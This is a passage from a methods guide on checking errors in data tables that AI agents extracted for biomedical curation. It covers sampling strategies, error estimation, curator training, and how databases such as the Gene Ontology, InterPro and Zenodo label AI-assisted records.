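This estimate assumes that all 14 errors are real, that the reviewers did not confer, and that every error is equally easy to find. The last assumption rarely holds. Suppose a sample contains ten typing errors and ten rule errors, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each typing error and a 30% chance of catching each rule error. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and both find the same 7.3. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 7.3, or about 17, although there are 20. Errors that both reviewers always miss, perhaps because both misunderstand a rule, don't affect the estimate.

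### Full, random and risk-based review

A curator can read every record, a random sample, or only the records most likely to be wrong. The table compares these options, assuming that 200 records are wrong, that one in ten of the high-risk records is wrong, and that the reviewer catches 80% of the errors.

| Review | Records read | Hours | Errors found | Measures the table's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
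| Full | 10,000 | 500 | 160 | Yes, after correction for missed errors |
| Random sample | 300 | 15 | About 5 | Yes |
| High-risk sample | 300 | 15 | 24 | No |

Full review is worthwhile for small datasets and for records that affect patients, although in this example it still leaves 40 errors, and probably more if the reviewer tires. Checking a high-risk sample finds about five times as many errors per hour as checking a random one, but the sample's error rate applies only to the records selected. It will also miss mistakes that nobody thought of as risky. Curators should therefore use both samples and calculate the table's error rate from the random one alone.

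Two proposals from medicine match the amount of checking to the risk. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* sorts types of data into three levels of automation according to their complexity and the harm an error could do. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* discusses Quicker, a system that drafts treatment guidelines and extracted numbers with a precision of only about 72%. Because checking everything again would cancel the time saved, the paper recommends a short human checklist covering the main outcomes of the most influential trials and a sample of studies that only just qualified for inclusion.

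The model's own confidence is a weak guide to risk. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers checked the 40 items from clinical trial plans for which a model had given its lowest confidence scores and found five wrong (12.5%). They found no errors in a random sample of 24 of the remaining items, but a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the higher-confidence items could have been wrong almost as often. Models' confidence scores were also unreliable in the tests on policy papers.

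Signs of risk that don't depend on the model's reported confidence are more useful. In the fasting table, the high-risk group could include values read from figures, values from papers that exist only as scans, and records on which two models disagree. It could also include genes with unusually large changes, since other researchers are most likely to follow these up.

### From one error to the whole class

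If the error rate is 2%, correcting the six wrong records in the sample leaves about 194 wrong records in the table. The curator should also find out why each record is wrong and which others share the cause. Suppose all six come from paper 12, where the agent treated fed/fasted ratios as fasted/fed. The remaining 194 records from that paper are probably wrong too, and a script can correct all 200 at once.

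The same misunderstanding may have affected other papers. The curator can check the direction of one comparison in each of the 50 papers, which takes a few hours and covers the whole table. The curator should then add a clearer rule to the skill and a row with the failed case to the test file. After rerunning the script, the curator can use the version history to confirm that only the intended records changed.

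To check whether the corrected table meets the limit, the curator has to draw a new sample, because the corrections were designed to fix the errors in the old one. If the new sample also fails and the errors have no common cause, full review or a better agent may be the only remedies.

A new model, a revised skill or a changed database interface can introduce errors that the last audit could not have found. Rerunning the pilot takes little work and will reveal large changes. The curator can also run the new version on papers the old one has already processed and compare the records. If 400 of the 10,000 records differ, checking a sample of those 400 will show whether the changes are improvements. The curator should still check a few sources from scratch, since both versions can make the same error or omission.

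Between audits, curators' daily corrections provide some evidence of the agent's accuracy. Wood and colleagues recommend logging every AI suggestion that curators reject and every item they add by hand. Rejections point to records the agent got wrong, and additions point to records it missed. Neither count includes errors that curators overlooked, so rejections could fall because the agent has improved or because curators have stopped looking closely. Wood and colleagues also suggest asking researchers to check the facts extracted from their own papers, if the checking is quick enough.

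### Training curators to check agents

A team should not leave the audit to its least experienced member, who may miss errors that a specialist would catch. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes a test in which several curators judged AI-written definitions of new ontology terms. Only the more expert curators noticed that some plausible definitions were subtly wrong.

Even expert curators need to learn how agents work. The Gene Ontology workshop gave them four exercises. They first had the agent create and edit simple files. They then searched for papers on a yeast gene and looked up ontology terms, the exercise that produced the invented abstracts. In the third, they directed the agent to write a script comparing gene functions across species and judged its output against existing curated records. In the last, they were given an incomplete fruit fly pathway, with every molecular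 function marked as unknown, and asked to find the functions and the evidence.

Of the 37 participants, 21 completed all four exercises, and another ten reached the third. Carbon and colleagues ran the agents on a shared server, which kept them away from the participants' own files and meant that nobody had to install software or buy a subscription. Several participants reported that their institutions would not have let them install Claude Code. The server and the model together cost about $388. In *Challenges with deploying agentic AI for biomedical data integration and curation*, Mungall, one of the organisers, lists training and access among the main obstacles to using agents.

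Most survey respondents found the workshop relevant to their work, but the survey did not test whether they became better at finding errors. A later workshop could measure this by giving participants records with planted errors before and after the training. The exercise might also help participants, since the clinicians who had met AI errors before reported checking more carefully. However, the survey of clinicians can't show that the experience was the cause.

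### What databases require and how they label AI work

Databases and repositories have so far kept people in charge of what they publish. The Gene Ontology requires a trained curator to review each AI-derived link between a gene and a term before it counts as an experimental finding. The curator must verify the evidence and check that the link is accurate and follows the project's rules. The Gene Ontology also leaves out functions that AI models predict from protein sequences, because the predictions are not yet precise enough.

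Repositories from several fields compared their practices on 7 October 2026 at a London session of the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation for data sharing. Macneil reports that they use automated steps when data arrive, during review before publication and when converting files. Some AI applications are already running and others are being tested. The participants considered human oversight essential and thought "AI-supported human curation" might be a more accurate name for the work. They don't yet have common guidelines for choosing, using and monitoring AI tools but plan to keep working towards them.

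Rules on labelling also differ between databases. InterPro, which groups proteins into families, uses a language model to write names and descriptions for some of its entries. It labels these entries "unreviewed", "reviewed", or "reviewed and updated" if the curator changed something (InterPro, 2024). New AI entries start as unreviewed, and InterPro warns users in its documentation that a curator may not have checked them. Since release 103.0, users can also filter entries by curation status (InterPro, 2024).

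Zenodo, a general research repository at CERN, published its rules for AI in *AI Usage Notice v1.0*, last revised on 31 July 2026. The rules require a prominent label on any text suggested by AI and any curation check that involved AI. Zenodo plans to use AI to suggest titles, keywords and other metadata, and depositors will have to review and accept each suggestion. One AI check compares a deposit with the description of its EU grant. A mismatch doesn't block the deposit, and human curators still verify the deposit in full.

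An older standard, the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO), has terms that combine the type of evidence with whether a human or a computer made the claim. It does not specify how to describe a record that an agent drafted and a curator approved after a glance. Wood and colleagues call for a common way to flag AI output across databases.

Until one exists, a curator can store the model, the skill version, the date and the reviewer's name with each record. The status field should also distinguish records that someone compared with their papers from records that only belong to an audited batch. If the curator of the fasting table checked 300 of the 10,000 published records, an honest label for the other 9,700 would be "AI-extracted, batch audited" rather than "reviewed", with a link to the estimated error rate and recall.
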